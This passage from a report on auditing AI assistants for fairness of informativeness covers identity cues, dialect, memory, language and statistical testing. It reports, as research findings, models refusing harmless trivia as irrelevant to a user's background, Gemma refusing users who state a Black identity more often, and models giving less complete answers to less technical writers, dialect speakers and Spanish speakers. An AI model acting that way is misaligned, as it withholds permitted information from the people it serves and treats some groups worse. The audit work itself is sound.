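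The biographies also make the expert gap hard to interpret. The lung specialist says he knows the clinical literature, and the pharmacist claims to be very familiar with the drugs. These statements are evidence of what each person knows, so leaving out a basic explanation is more reasonable than it would be if the assistant had only a job title. Two of the experts also say they have struggled or failed to quit, which might steer an assistant towards encouragement. An auditor could separate these influences by giving two users the same smoking history and changing only the job, then adding the claim to know the literature in a third version.

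The audit included a biography with every question, so it can't show whether the biographies led to fewer facts for teenagers or more for adults. The figures for medicines also pool all four questions, one of which asks about quitting while pregnant, and US guidance does not recommend the drugs during pregnancy. The researchers asked that question with every biography, including those of the 68-year-olds. They did not check their word-matching program against human readers, and they call doing so the most important next step.

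The teenage gap in medicines is too large and too consistent across four companies' models to be due to chance. The expert gap is also consistent, but all six models received the same twelve biographies, so consistency across models doesn't remove the confounding.

### Which differences count as faults

A perfectly controlled test still needs a rule for deciding which changes are bad. Two studies from 2025 use different rules, so an answer that loses marks in one could gain them in the other.

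Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, treat any variation in answers between users as a fault. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as housing costs and gun control, on behalf of 100 invented people whose characteristics follow US census patterns. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were for each pair of people. A score of 1 would mean the program detected no difference in meaning. In November 2025 the average score was 0.86, with Grok 4 highest at 0.91 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest at 0.67. Answers were most consistent about the US trade deficit and least consistent about housing costs.

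Some of this variation has nothing to do with the user. There are many more than five true facts about housing costs, and a model may give different ones each time. To estimate this, the researchers asked each model about genetically modified food 100 times on behalf of a single invented person. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different people were less alike than repeated answers to that one person. If the user made no difference and the models were independent, 20 or more would show this pattern about once in 500 tries. The researchers also compared which organisations and other named things the answers mentioned. On that measure, only 14 of the 25 models varied more between people, and 14 or more would do so by chance about a third of the time.

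The biographies therefore probably changed the answers' meaning or emphasis, but there is much weaker evidence that they changed which named things the answers mentioned. The control also covers only one person and one topic, genetically modified food. Answers on that topic were among the more consistent even across different people, so comparing the control with an average over all topics would exaggerate the effect of the biographies.

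The similarity score can also fall when nobody loses information. When Banyas and colleagues asked whether the US–Mexico border was secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers for users under 21 formed a separate cluster that used analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card. Qwen3-Max's answers to the same question formed two clusters. Answers for one group of users, with an average age of 39, began with border enforcement, while those for a younger group with more women began with geography. The difference in Qwen3-Max's answers is more worrying because it may give people different impressions of a political issue. Both differences count as inconsistency in the score, although the researchers accept that some adaptation for children may be desirable. The score also doesn't measure how informative the answers are, so a model that gave everyone the same five trivial facts would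 get an excellent score.

*Who's Asking?* distinguishes changes in facts from changes in presentation. Akpinar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of factual questions, comparing users who might plausibly ask each question with users chosen at random. They counted any change in accuracy as a weakness, even an improvement. On yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 40% of the time without a user biography, 48% with a relevant user's biography and 18% with a random user's. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53%, 55% and 44%. These gaps appeared even though every prompt in the main tests included an instruction to be an objective question-answering assistant.

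The researchers then examined 2,000 cases in which a random user's biography changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to that user. One model told a Colombian swimmer that a question about the inventor of the hovercraft did not seem related to their background. Another refused to tell a safecracker which European country's parliament is called the Vouli, and warned them about illegal activities.

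On simple trivia questions, a random biography lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy from 88% to 60% but hardly affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant biographies. But the smoking audit shows that even much newer models can leave out different facts for different users in open-ended answers.

Akpinar and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge how well each answer suited its user. "Expertise match" scores how well the answer's complexity fits the user's apparent knowledge, and "context relevance" scores how well it connects with the user's interests or circumstances. A separate measure penalises stereotypes. The library-card analogy would lower a model's score in *ConsistencyAI*, but could raise its expertise match in this evaluation if the facts stayed correct.

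This is closer to what an auditor needs, but an answer can still score higher on the fit measures by leaving facts out. The AI judge was given the question, the answer and the biography, but not the correct answer, so it could give a high fit score to a short answer for a "young student" even if that answer left out something important. An auditor should measure fact recall and fit separately, and not let a good fit score make up for missing facts.

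### Do biographies resemble real use?

People rarely describe their fishing trips before asking a science question, so these tests may measure how models respond to caricatures. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is rare in ordinary use and that language models tend to exaggerate when they write biographies, which may have inflated the results. Yousefi and colleagues add that a one-line description differs from what an assistant learns about someone over many conversations.

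The best reply is that an assistant with memory can receive a description of the user that the user never typed. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied data from 80 ChatGPT users, who had obtained it under European privacy law and donated it. The data contained 2,050 saved memories, 96% of which ChatGPT had created without an explicit request. An example in the paper describes a user who fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. The researchers found health information in the memories of 35% of the users and details of economic identity in those of 62%. So a model's input may well include a line about a user's work or illness before an unrelated question.

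Real memories still differ from the test biographies. They are usually separate statements about projects, preferences and circumstances, without Alexei's broken English or a complete life story. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details such as race, religion or health unless the user asks, although the donated data suggest that it sometimes did. The users in this sample had each held at least 100 conversations, and nearly three-quarters were men, so other people's memories may contain less or different information. GPT-4o labelled the sensitive content, and its labels matched the researchers' on 74% of the entries they checked. Akpinar and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know exactly how companies' systems use stored information.

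Some evidence suggests that stored information can interfere with unrelated answers. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant memories often made it harder for models to work out what users wanted, and described such failures in a large commercial assistant. These findings support testing how memories affect answers, but they don't show that some groups lose more information than others.

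A more serious problem is that different ways of conveying the same identity can produce different results. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts asked for advice on health, salaries and the law, in cases where the user's race and gender should not matter. The researchers conveyed those traits through first names, earlier conversations or a line formatted as a memory, such as "User is a Black male", and also used dialect to suggest race.

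For each prompt, the researchers measured how much a cue changed the model's answer compared with its answer without the cue. The patterns of change were almost identical when the type of cue was the same but the user's race differed, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.66 when the race was the same but the type of cue differed, so the type of cue affected the answers more than the race it indicated did. With names and earlier conversations, Black and white users got nearly the same results on average. Explicit labels and dialect more often produced a difference, and for GPT-5.2's legal advice, the direction of the difference also depended on the cue.

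These answers were a single word or number, so the study doesn't measure informativeness, but it gives auditors a strong reason not to generalise from one kind of cue. Weeber and colleagues similarly found, using 1,666 questions on topics including medical advice and political writing, that no single cue consistently reproduced the effects of real conversation histories. OpenAI's study of user names, which found no difference in overall quality, therefore can't rule out a gap for stated identities, and *Who's Asking?* can't establish a gap for names. Writing style is a further complication, since *Dialect vs Demographics* reports fewer refusals for users who wrote in a dialect than for those who stated an identity.

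There is little evidence that biographies can substitute for real users. Weeber and colleagues cite a small experiment by Wang and colleagues, who compared written profiles with diverse real users on thirteen questions and two commercial models and found the profiles promising. Thirteen questions are too few to justify treating profiles and real users as interchangeable.

Stated biographies are still useful for discovering how a model can fail. They take little effort to write, they make the cue clear, and auditors can use a sharp result, such as the compounding of education and nationality, to decide where to look next. But they can't show how much information the average user loses. To measure that, auditors have to test cues that occur in ordinary use and check whether the gap remains.

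Yan and colleagues wrote matched five-turn conversations. In one version, each of the user's messages contained a hint about identity, such as a food or hobby. In the other, neutral filler replaced the hints. An auditor can test memory the same way. One test account could store that the user left school at 15, and another a neutral statement of similar length. The auditor would then ask both accounts the same questions in new chats, several times each, and compare fact recall. If the gap found with biographies persists, it could affect people who have forgotten that they mentioned their schooling. If it disappears, the problem may mainly affect users who describe themselves in the question.

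## Testing what changes when users write differently

Every user's messages show their language, dialect, vocabulary and spelling, so these cues are more common than stated identities, but they are also harder to test. An auditor can test a biography by adding a sentence and leaving the question alone, whereas testing a way of writing usually requires rewriting the question, which may slightly change what it asks. If the answer then contains fewer facts, the assistant may have told the user less because of how they wrote, or it may only have answered a narrower question.

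### Keeping the request the same

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, show how easily rewriting a text in another dialect changes other things too. They examined a public collection of tweets in African American English, each paired with a crowdworker's standard American English version. Hofmann and colleagues had used these pairs in a 2024 study of language models' prejudice against the dialect. But the workers had instructions to correct punctuation, spell out abbreviations and remove emoticons, which made the standard versions more formal. Many workers also removed swear words they were supposed to keep, and in over 10% of pairs the original contained more swearing than the standard version. Models tend to respond to offensive text with offensive text, so a worse response to the original tweet could be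 due to the swearing instead of the dialect.

Changes of meaning can be harder to spot in medical questions. For the MIRA benchmark, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 questions in different styles, and two medically trained co-authors approved all 480 versions. One question is about how the HPV vaccine produces immunity, but an approved version changes this to how the vaccine protects "the immune system". Another question mentions the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire. One Chinese version is about how people can judge whether they worry too much and how the scoring works, but it doesn't mention any questionnaire. An assistant could reasonably answer that version without giving the GAD-7's scoring rules.

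A fact checklist can help catch such changes before the test. The auditor shows each version of a question to a different expert, who hasn't seen the other versions, and asks which facts a good answer needs. If the lists differ, the auditor can ask the experts whether the wording caused the difference and, if so, rewrite the question.

Making small changes also helps. "Is this jacket machine washable?" and "This jacket machine washable?" differ by one verb and clearly mean the same thing. For larger changes, the auditor can compare the versions' length and emotional tone, as *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) did with patients' messages. But automatic measures of tone are unreliable. In that study, converting cancer patients' messages to lower case lowered their average sentiment score from −0.74 to −0.94.

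None of these checks establishes that anyone really writes that way. Harvey and colleagues therefore regard text written by speakers of the dialect as the gold standard. They advise against asking a language model to imitate a dialect, because models exaggerate its features. For auditors who can't afford to recruit speakers, they suggest Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists. It changes grammar but not vocabulary. When converting sentences to Appalachian English, it altered some so heavily that the researchers discarded them, and when converting to Chicano English, it left many unchanged. Harvey and colleagues say that tests using text generated this way can show bias against text in a dialect, but not against the people who speak it.

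In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías defend synthetic dialect by arguing that different people writing freely would also vary the difficulty of the prompts. That is a real drawback, but their own synthetic prompts have problems that native speakers would probably have caught. The Singaporean English instruction lacks two features that the paper says it contains, and the African American English one, as printed, includes a scrambled phrase. An auditor can limit variation in difficulty by asking speakers to rewrite a fixed set of questions, then asking other speakers whether each version sounds natural and still makes the same request.

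### Plainer words in medical questions

MIRA varies a question's language (English or Chinese), its register (formal or colloquial) and what Xu and colleagues call its health-literacy signal, meaning how technical and clearly structured its wording is. It includes every combination of the three, so a question can be formal without being technical. It also varies how the user opens the message and whether the user cites a medical authority or acknowledges that the assistant is not a doctor. The researchers sent all 4,320 prompts, 72 for each question, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B.

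The main score measures underinformative simplification, the loss of medical substance, so plain wording alone doesn't raise it. The scale runs from 1, for a fully informative answer, to 5, for an answer with no medical content. The most important boundary is between 2 and 3. An answer scores 2 if it softens a detail or two but still lets the user make a basic judgement. It scores 3 if vague language replaces a threshold, timeline, mechanism, risk or next step that the user needs, such as "High levels could be concerning" instead of a blood-sugar figure. GPT-5.4-mini scored all the answers. On a sample of 230, it gave the same score as human reviewers 82% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

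The models almost never refused or added prominent disclaimers. Less technical wording from users raised the simplification score by 0.117 points, while colloquial wording made practically no difference (−0.003). The models therefore gave less information to people who avoided technical language, not to everyone who wrote casually.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may infer from such wording that the user knows little, and then simplify the content as well as the language. The study's design can't confirm this hypothesis. Technical terms also specify what the user wants to know, so some of the plainer questions may have been requests for less information. Some apparently irrelevant phrases also had at least as large an effect. In English, for example, citing a medical authority in the question raised the simplification score by 0.116.

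The average change was only 0.117, but a minority of answers got noticeably worse while most kept the same score. Xu and colleagues compared 2,160 matched pairs for each model. Depending on the model, the less technical question got an answer at least one point worse in 17% to 26% of pairs, and at least two points worse in 1% to 3%. In one of the larger drops, GPT-5.4 left out the cut-off for a low glycaemic index and how it relates to controlling blood sugar after meals. Some less technical questions must have got better answers, because otherwise the average change would be larger. An auditor should report how often the less technical question did better as well as worse.

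The researchers also collected 300 real posts from Reddit and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. Models that simplified more in the benchmark tended to simplify more on these posts too, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.87 across the measures. This is evidence that MIRA ranks models sensibly. It doesn't show that people who write less technically get less information in real use, because the posts were about different things.

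### Typing errors and tone

Adding typing errors to a message largely avoids the problem of changing what the user asks for. Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages in nine ways. Five changes were mechanical: typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, all lower case and all capitals. For the other four, a small language model swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the patient sound more uncertain or more dramatic. The messages came from 61 cancer cases and 147 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. The researchers had excluded cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically.

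They asked four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) whether each patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinician or receive further clinical resources. All nine alterations changed the models' advice about managing at home, by about 7% to 9% on average. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at 12.9%.

Most of the alterations also led the models to recommend less care. Extra spaces raised the rate of reduced care by about 4% for both home management and visits. Typos raised it by 1.9% for visits but had no reliable effect for home management. With extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

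The results for spaces and typos are the most useful to an auditor, because those changes left the medical content the same. The uncertain and dramatic versions are harder to interpret. A patient who thinks they might have chest pain has told the doctor something different from one who is sure, so different advice could be reasonable. The study also used models that are now old, and it measured what they recommended rather than how much they explained.

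### Dialect and stated identity

Harvey and colleagues designed their framework for auditing a finished chatbot, which may behave differently from the model inside it. The auditor collects realistic questions, rewrites them in several dialects, sends them to the chatbot and compares the quality of the answers. The standard for a good answer depends on the chatbot's purpose. For example, a shopping assistant should answer a direct question, but a tutor may be right not to give away the solution.

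The researchers tried the framework on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They made 720 prompts from questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what customers ask. The prompts were in standard American English and five other varieties of English, and some had typos or no punctuation. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English.

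Leaving out forms of "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do, made a particularly large difference. When a question about a specific product included the verb, Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts). When an otherwise identical question left it out, the error rate was 69% (25 of 36), because Rufus searched for other products instead of answering. Rufus probably failed to recognise the question, and need not have inferred anything about the customer. Whatever the cause, customers who leave out the verb get worse service, though Amazon might be able to fix this by training Rufus on more varied grammar.

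Testing Rufus by hand was slow, so the researchers also built a copy from GPT-4o-mini and instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. The copy matched Rufus more than 90% of the time in whether it expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification. An auditor who relies on a copy should also calculate kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

Haq and Saldías reached an apparently opposite conclusion about dialect. They had two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In three conditions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man. In the other three, the user stated no identity, and the instruction was written in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English. The researchers counted refusals among over 24,000 responses and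 measured how closely the other responses matched the Wikipedia text.

Qwen never refused. Gemma refused the user who said he was Black 7.5 percentage points more often than the user who said he was white. Their prompts differed by one word, so the comparison is well matched. Gemma refused much less often when users did not state an identity. Across both models, the answers to those users were also about 0.015 closer to Wikipedia on a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. Haq and Saldías conclude that users get better results by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it.

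However, the paper's own counts suggest that leaving out the stated identity mattered more than using a dialect. Nearly all the refusals were indirect, such as asking the user for the full prompt. The table shows how many indirect refusals Gemma gave in four of the conditions, each with about 2,200 prompts.

| Condition | Indirect refusals |
|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | 630 |
| African American English, no stated identity | 116 |
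| Standard American English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Singaporean English, no stated identity | 16 |

African American English led to slightly more refusals than standard English, and only Singaporean English led to fewer. Answers to African American English also scored about 0.003 lower than answers to standard English on similarity to Wikipedia, while answers to Singaporean English scored about 0.007 higher. Such small differences in one-sentence answers don't show that any user learned more.

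The researchers attribute the refusals to safety training that reacts to explicit mentions of identity. That may be right, but only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were explicit policy refusals, and many of the others could reflect confusion about the task. The dialect prompts also received slightly more negative answers than the prompts with stated identities, particularly about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías warn that safeguards may work less consistently when only a user's writing suggests who they are. The less guarded answers were sometimes more informative. For example, answers about a former US congressman mostly referred vaguely to legal trouble when users stated a Black or Singaporean identity, while the answers to dialect prompts mentioned his conviction.

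Models' training may help explain why they handle some dialects poorly. Haq and Saldías cite research that found African American English in less than 0.2% of the documents in major training datasets, and other research that found reward models tended to give it lower scores.

### Real conversations before a fixed question

An auditor can keep the questions the same and change only the conversation before them. For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various AI models from a dataset that records each person's background. They placed each conversation before the same questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B then answered yes or no, or gave a salary.

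Both models' answers varied with the user's ethnicity, gender and age. In some subject areas, the difference between Black and white users, or between women and men, was statistically significant for more than half of the questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. With thousands of conversations, the test can detect very small shifts in the probability of a "yes", so this doesn't mean that half of the answers changed. On the paper's charts, the overall effects of gender and ethnicity on yes/no answers are mostly within 0.1 in log odds, which would change a 50% chance of "yes" by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The largest average salary difference was just over $400. For the medical and legal topics, the researchers also chose the versions of the questions on which each model was most uncertain, which probably made its answers easier to sway.

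No group did consistently better or worse. Both models suggested lower salaries to Black users than to white users, but were more likely to tell Black users to seek medical attention for the same symptoms. Llama suggested higher salaries to women than to men, yet both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for benefits. Older users were less likely to be told to see a doctor. The two models' biases tended to point in the same direction on medical questions (a correlation of 0.68) and in opposite directions on legal ones (−0.52).

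This design keeps the final question identical and uses people's own writing instead of artificial dialect. However, it can't isolate the effect of writing style, because people in different groups may have discussed different topics, and some may have stated their identity outright. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results for Black users may not apply to African Americans. The yes/no format also can't detect omissions. To measure informativeness, an auditor could follow the same conversations with open questions and score the answers for fact recall.

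### English and Spanish

Translation changes every word of a question, so a test that compares languages depends heavily on what the auditor expects the answer to contain. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested chatbots' election information in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that researches extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, they asked six chatbots about voting in ten US states, in English and Spanish. For each state, they asked 15 ordinary questions and five that contained false or misleading claims, collecting 2,400 answers. Beforehand, they listed everything a voter would need to know for each ordinary question, including deadlines and exceptions. This resembles a fact checklist, but they gave each answer an overall grade instead of counting its facts.

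The chatbots answered 71% of the ordinary questions accurately and completely in English, and 55% in Spanish. About 64% of this difference came from unclear or incomplete answers, which typically got the main point right but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot. The share of outdated or incorrect answers was also higher in Spanish, at 18% compared with 12% in English. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones.

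All six chatbots did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% in English to 82% in Spanish, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. On the basic question of whether a voter could vote by mail, 77% of English answers were complete, compared with 42% of Spanish ones. But when a question contained a false claim, the chatbots rejected it almost as often in Spanish (89%) as in English (91%). The researchers think extensive news coverage and fact-checking make the best-known false claims easier to refute.

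Some of the gap may arise because the chatbots searched the web less often or less effectively for Spanish speakers. Overall, about a third of ordinary answers that cited no sources were complete, compared with fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish. When replying to false claims, the chatbots included no links in one in six Spanish answers, compared with about 3% of English ones.

The researchers asked each question only once per chatbot and language, so the results for one chatbot in one state are unreliable. They chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, and tested five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces instead of the products voters use. A language model flagged possible omissions before people graded the answers. This could exaggerate the gap if the model recognised facts less reliably in Spanish. To check the grading, analysts compared English and Spanish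 answers side by side for 25 questions with especially large differences.

The Spanish result doesn't apply to every language or subject. In MIRA, Chinese questions received slightly more informative answers than English ones, by about 0.15 of a point. Of the five main models, only Llama 3.3 did worse in Chinese. One plausible reason is that Chinese medical guidance is plentiful, while most detailed material on US state election rules is in English. Less technical wording reduced informativeness by about the same amount in both languages, so the effects of wording and language did not compound, unlike those of schooling and nationality in the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues.

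### Why one cue is not enough

An auditor who tests only one cue can miss a serious gap or report one that few users experience. An auditor who tested Gemma only with stated identities would conclude that Black users face many more refusals, but testing only with African American English would show almost no difference from standard English. The first result may apply to users who have told the assistant their race or whose race is in its memory, and the second to users whose writing is the only clue. An audit report should therefore name the cue behind each gap. It should not average across cues, because an advantage under one can cancel a penalty under another.

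The choice of questions can mislead in the same way. If the election researchers had used only false claims, they would have found the chatbots about equally good in English and Spanish.

Testing only one cue can also lead a company to choose the wrong fix. Removing stated identities from prompts might reduce Gemma's refusals, but it wouldn't help a customer whose question Rufus mistakes for a product search, or a Spanish-speaking voter who gets an answer that leaves out a deadline.

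Real users also send several cues at once, such as a remembered identity, a dialect and typos. Combinations mattered for Rufus, which made significantly more mistakes with Singaporean English containing typos than with standard English containing typos. Haq and Saldías did not combine a stated identity with a dialect, so their results can't show what happens when a user has both. An auditor can find out by writing four versions of each question: one with neither cue, one with only the identity, one with only the dialect, and one with both. The combinations that occur most often in the product's conversations are a sensible place to start.

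## Separating unequal treatment from differences in what users ask

Matched prompts keep the request the same, so a stable gap between the answers must come from the user cue. In real conversations, one group may ask about different subjects, write shorter questions or use a different model. Each of these can lower the average informativeness of the answers that group receives, even if the assistant would answer identical requests equally well. An auditor who finds a gap has to establish that it is larger than chance would explain. If the gap comes from real conversations, the auditor also has to estimate how much of it reflects unequal answers to similar questions.

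### Measuring random variation

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a medical AI agent changes its decisions when given the same prompt again. The researchers ran sixteen invented cases ten times each and recorded six yes/no decisions per case, such as whether to admit the patient. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Neither model size nor developer explained the differences, so an auditor has to measure this baseline rate on the assistant being audited.

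Without a baseline for how often a model changes its judgement when the prompt stays the same, ordinary inconsistency can look like discrimination. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that grade call-centre staff. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 5.41% of its judgements when identity details changed and 1.33% when the prompt stayed the same. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 10.88% and 9.00%, so most of its changes would probably have happened even if the identity details had stayed the same.

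A rate close to the baseline doesn't show that an assistant is fair, however. For a yes/no outcome, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

expected rate of change between two users = average baseline for the two users + (difference in probability)²

Suppose an assistant mentions a drug interaction in 50% of its answers to one user and 40% of its answers to another. Two answers to the first user will differ on whether they mention it 50% of the time, and two answers to the second will differ 48% of the time, so the baseline is the average, 49%. One answer to each user will differ 50% of the time. This is only one percentage point above the baseline, although the second user misses the warning in ten more answers out of every hundred.

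The auditor should therefore record which user got more, not just whether the answers differed. For fact recall, the auditor subtracts one user's score from the other's. For a single fact, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which takes the pairs where only one user got the fact and checks whether they favour one user more often than expected by chance.

Some auditors try to remove random variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero. This can distort the gap between users. Suppose that at the normal setting, a model mentions a fact to one user 55% of the time and to another 45% of the time. If it always gave its most likely answer instead, the first user would always get the fact and the second never would. A gap between 95% and 60% would disappear, because both users would always get the fact. It is better to use the product's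 normal setting and repeat the prompts.

### Counting questions instead of answers

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from variation in the model's answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the same questions reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to account for both. Applied to an audit, his method is to average the repeated answers to each question for each user, subtract one average from the other, and treat the result as a single observation. The uncertainty in the overall gap is then:

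standard error = standard deviation of the question-level gaps ÷ √(number of questions)

Suppose an auditor asks 20 questions 50 times each for two users and finds an average gap of 0.07 between them. If the gaps for individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is 0.20 ÷ √20, or about 0.045. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.09 on either side of the estimate, so it includes zero. If the auditor treated the 1,000 pairs of answers as independent, with a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error would be about 0.01 and the gap would seem clearly different from zero.

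Questions can also form clusters, such as several about the same medicine or translations of the same question. Miller found that accounting for clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) shows how having only a few questions limits a test. Young and Matthews gave models descriptions of patients in pain, changed only the patient's race and sex or a name suggesting them, and compared each version with the one about a white man. With six cases, the smallest P value their case-level test could produce was 2/64, or 0.031, even if all six cases differed in the same direction. More repetitions could not lower it, and it was too high to remain significant after correction for the seven comparisons they made. They therefore relied mainly on 50 further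 cases written by clinicians.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which produced 1,386 comparisons between patients. Of these, 25 had a P value below 0.05. An auditor who published only those 25 could make fair models look biased.

The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false finding. The auditor sorts the P values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ *m*, where *m* is the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 ÷ (*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first P value above its threshold. With seven comparisons, the smallest P value must be at most 0.0071. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of findings that are false. The auditor compares the smallest P value with 0.05 × 1 ÷ *m*, the second with 0.05 × 2 ÷ *m*, and so on, then accepts every result up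 to the last one that passes.

An audit's result can depend on which comparisons the auditor corrects together for multiple testing. When Young and Matthews applied Holm's method to the seven comparisons for each outcome within a configuration, six differences remained significant, all of them higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. When they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to all 1,386 comparisons, none did. Both analyses are reasonable, but an auditor who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the conclusion they prefer. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects across every comparison between models, including those its user might not have planned to report.

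Other choices in the design can have the same effect. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing, shows that different plausible test procedures produce different fairness verdicts for the same open-weight model. Auditors should therefore write down the questions, cues, scoring rule and planned comparisons before they collect answers. Young and Matthews did not register their analyses in advance and describe them as exploratory.

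### Fixing the smallest gap that matters

A test that finds no significant gap may be too imprecise to detect one. To conclude that any gap is negligible, the auditor has to say beforehand how large a gap would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. This is called an equivalence test, and it normally uses a 90% interval.

Young and Matthews set the limit at one point on a ten-point pain scale, and every difference in pain ratings was within it. They acknowledge that one point is generous, but on the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences were also within a quarter of a point. The evidence on treatment was weaker. Of the 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid, 229 were within ten percentage points, but only 170 were within five. Their first study, with six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points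 in recommendations of strong opioids. Moderate differences in treatment therefore remain possible, even though the models rated pain almost equally.

For informativeness, the limit should depend on what users would lose. On the warfarin checklist described earlier, the warning about ibuprofen is worth 2 of 14 points. Leaving it out of one answer in five lowers average fact recall by only about 0.03, which could still be dangerous. Miller gives a formula for how many independent questions a test needs:

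n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A² ÷ K_A + σ_B² ÷ K_B) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest gap that matters, ω² is the variance of the true gap across questions, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of repeated answers to users A and B, and *K_A* and *K_B* are the numbers of repetitions. The first two numbers in the formula give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. In Miller's example, where ω² is 1/9 and the answers don't vary, detecting a gap of 0.03 takes about 969 questions. Detecting a gap of 0.10 would take 88. An audit with matched prompts may need fewer, because the same questions should be hard for the model whichever user asks them.

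Auditors can also use the formula to decide when to stop repeating questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited repetition would lower it only to about 6.6. Few auditors can write checklists for 969 questions, so they should also test the essential facts separately. Omitting a fact from one answer in five makes a difference of 0.20 in the score for that fact, which is usually much easier to detect than a difference of 0.03 in the total score.

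### Dividing a gap found in real conversations

Suppose an auditor scores real conversations from two invented groups of users and sorts their questions into detailed and short ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that are detailed | 80% | 40% |
| Fact recall on detailed questions | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Fact recall on short questions | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average fact recall | 0.86 | 0.70 |

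Group A's average is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86, and group B's is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.70. Group B asks fewer detailed questions, and it also gets less informative answers to both kinds. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate these two influences in 1955, and economists use a related method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study pay gaps:

gap = Σ (a_k − b_k) × (A_k + B_k) ÷ 2 + Σ (a_k + b_k) ÷ 2 × (A_k − B_k)

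For each type of question *k*, *a_k* and *b_k* are the shares of each group's questions that are of that type, and *A_k* and *B_k* are the groups' average scores on it. The first sum multiplies the differences in what the groups ask by the average scores:

(0.8 − 0.4) × 0.875 + (0.2 − 0.6) × 0.65 = 0.35 − 0.26 = 0.09

The second multiplies the differences in scores by the average shares:

0.6 × (0.90 − 0.85) + 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07

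So 0.09 of the gap comes from how the groups asked, and 0.07 comes from unequal answers to similar questions. This split depends partly on the use of averages. If the auditor instead used group A's scores and group B's shares, both parts would be 0.08. With group B's scores and group A's shares, they would be 0.10 and 0.06. This range is worth reporting, along with confidence intervals that treat each person's conversations as a cluster.

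The division can also reveal unequal answers that the overall averages hide. If the groups swapped habits, with group B asking detailed questions 80% of the time and group A 40%, group B would average 0.80 and group A 0.78. Group B would appear slightly better served, even though it still got less informative answers than group A to both kinds of question.

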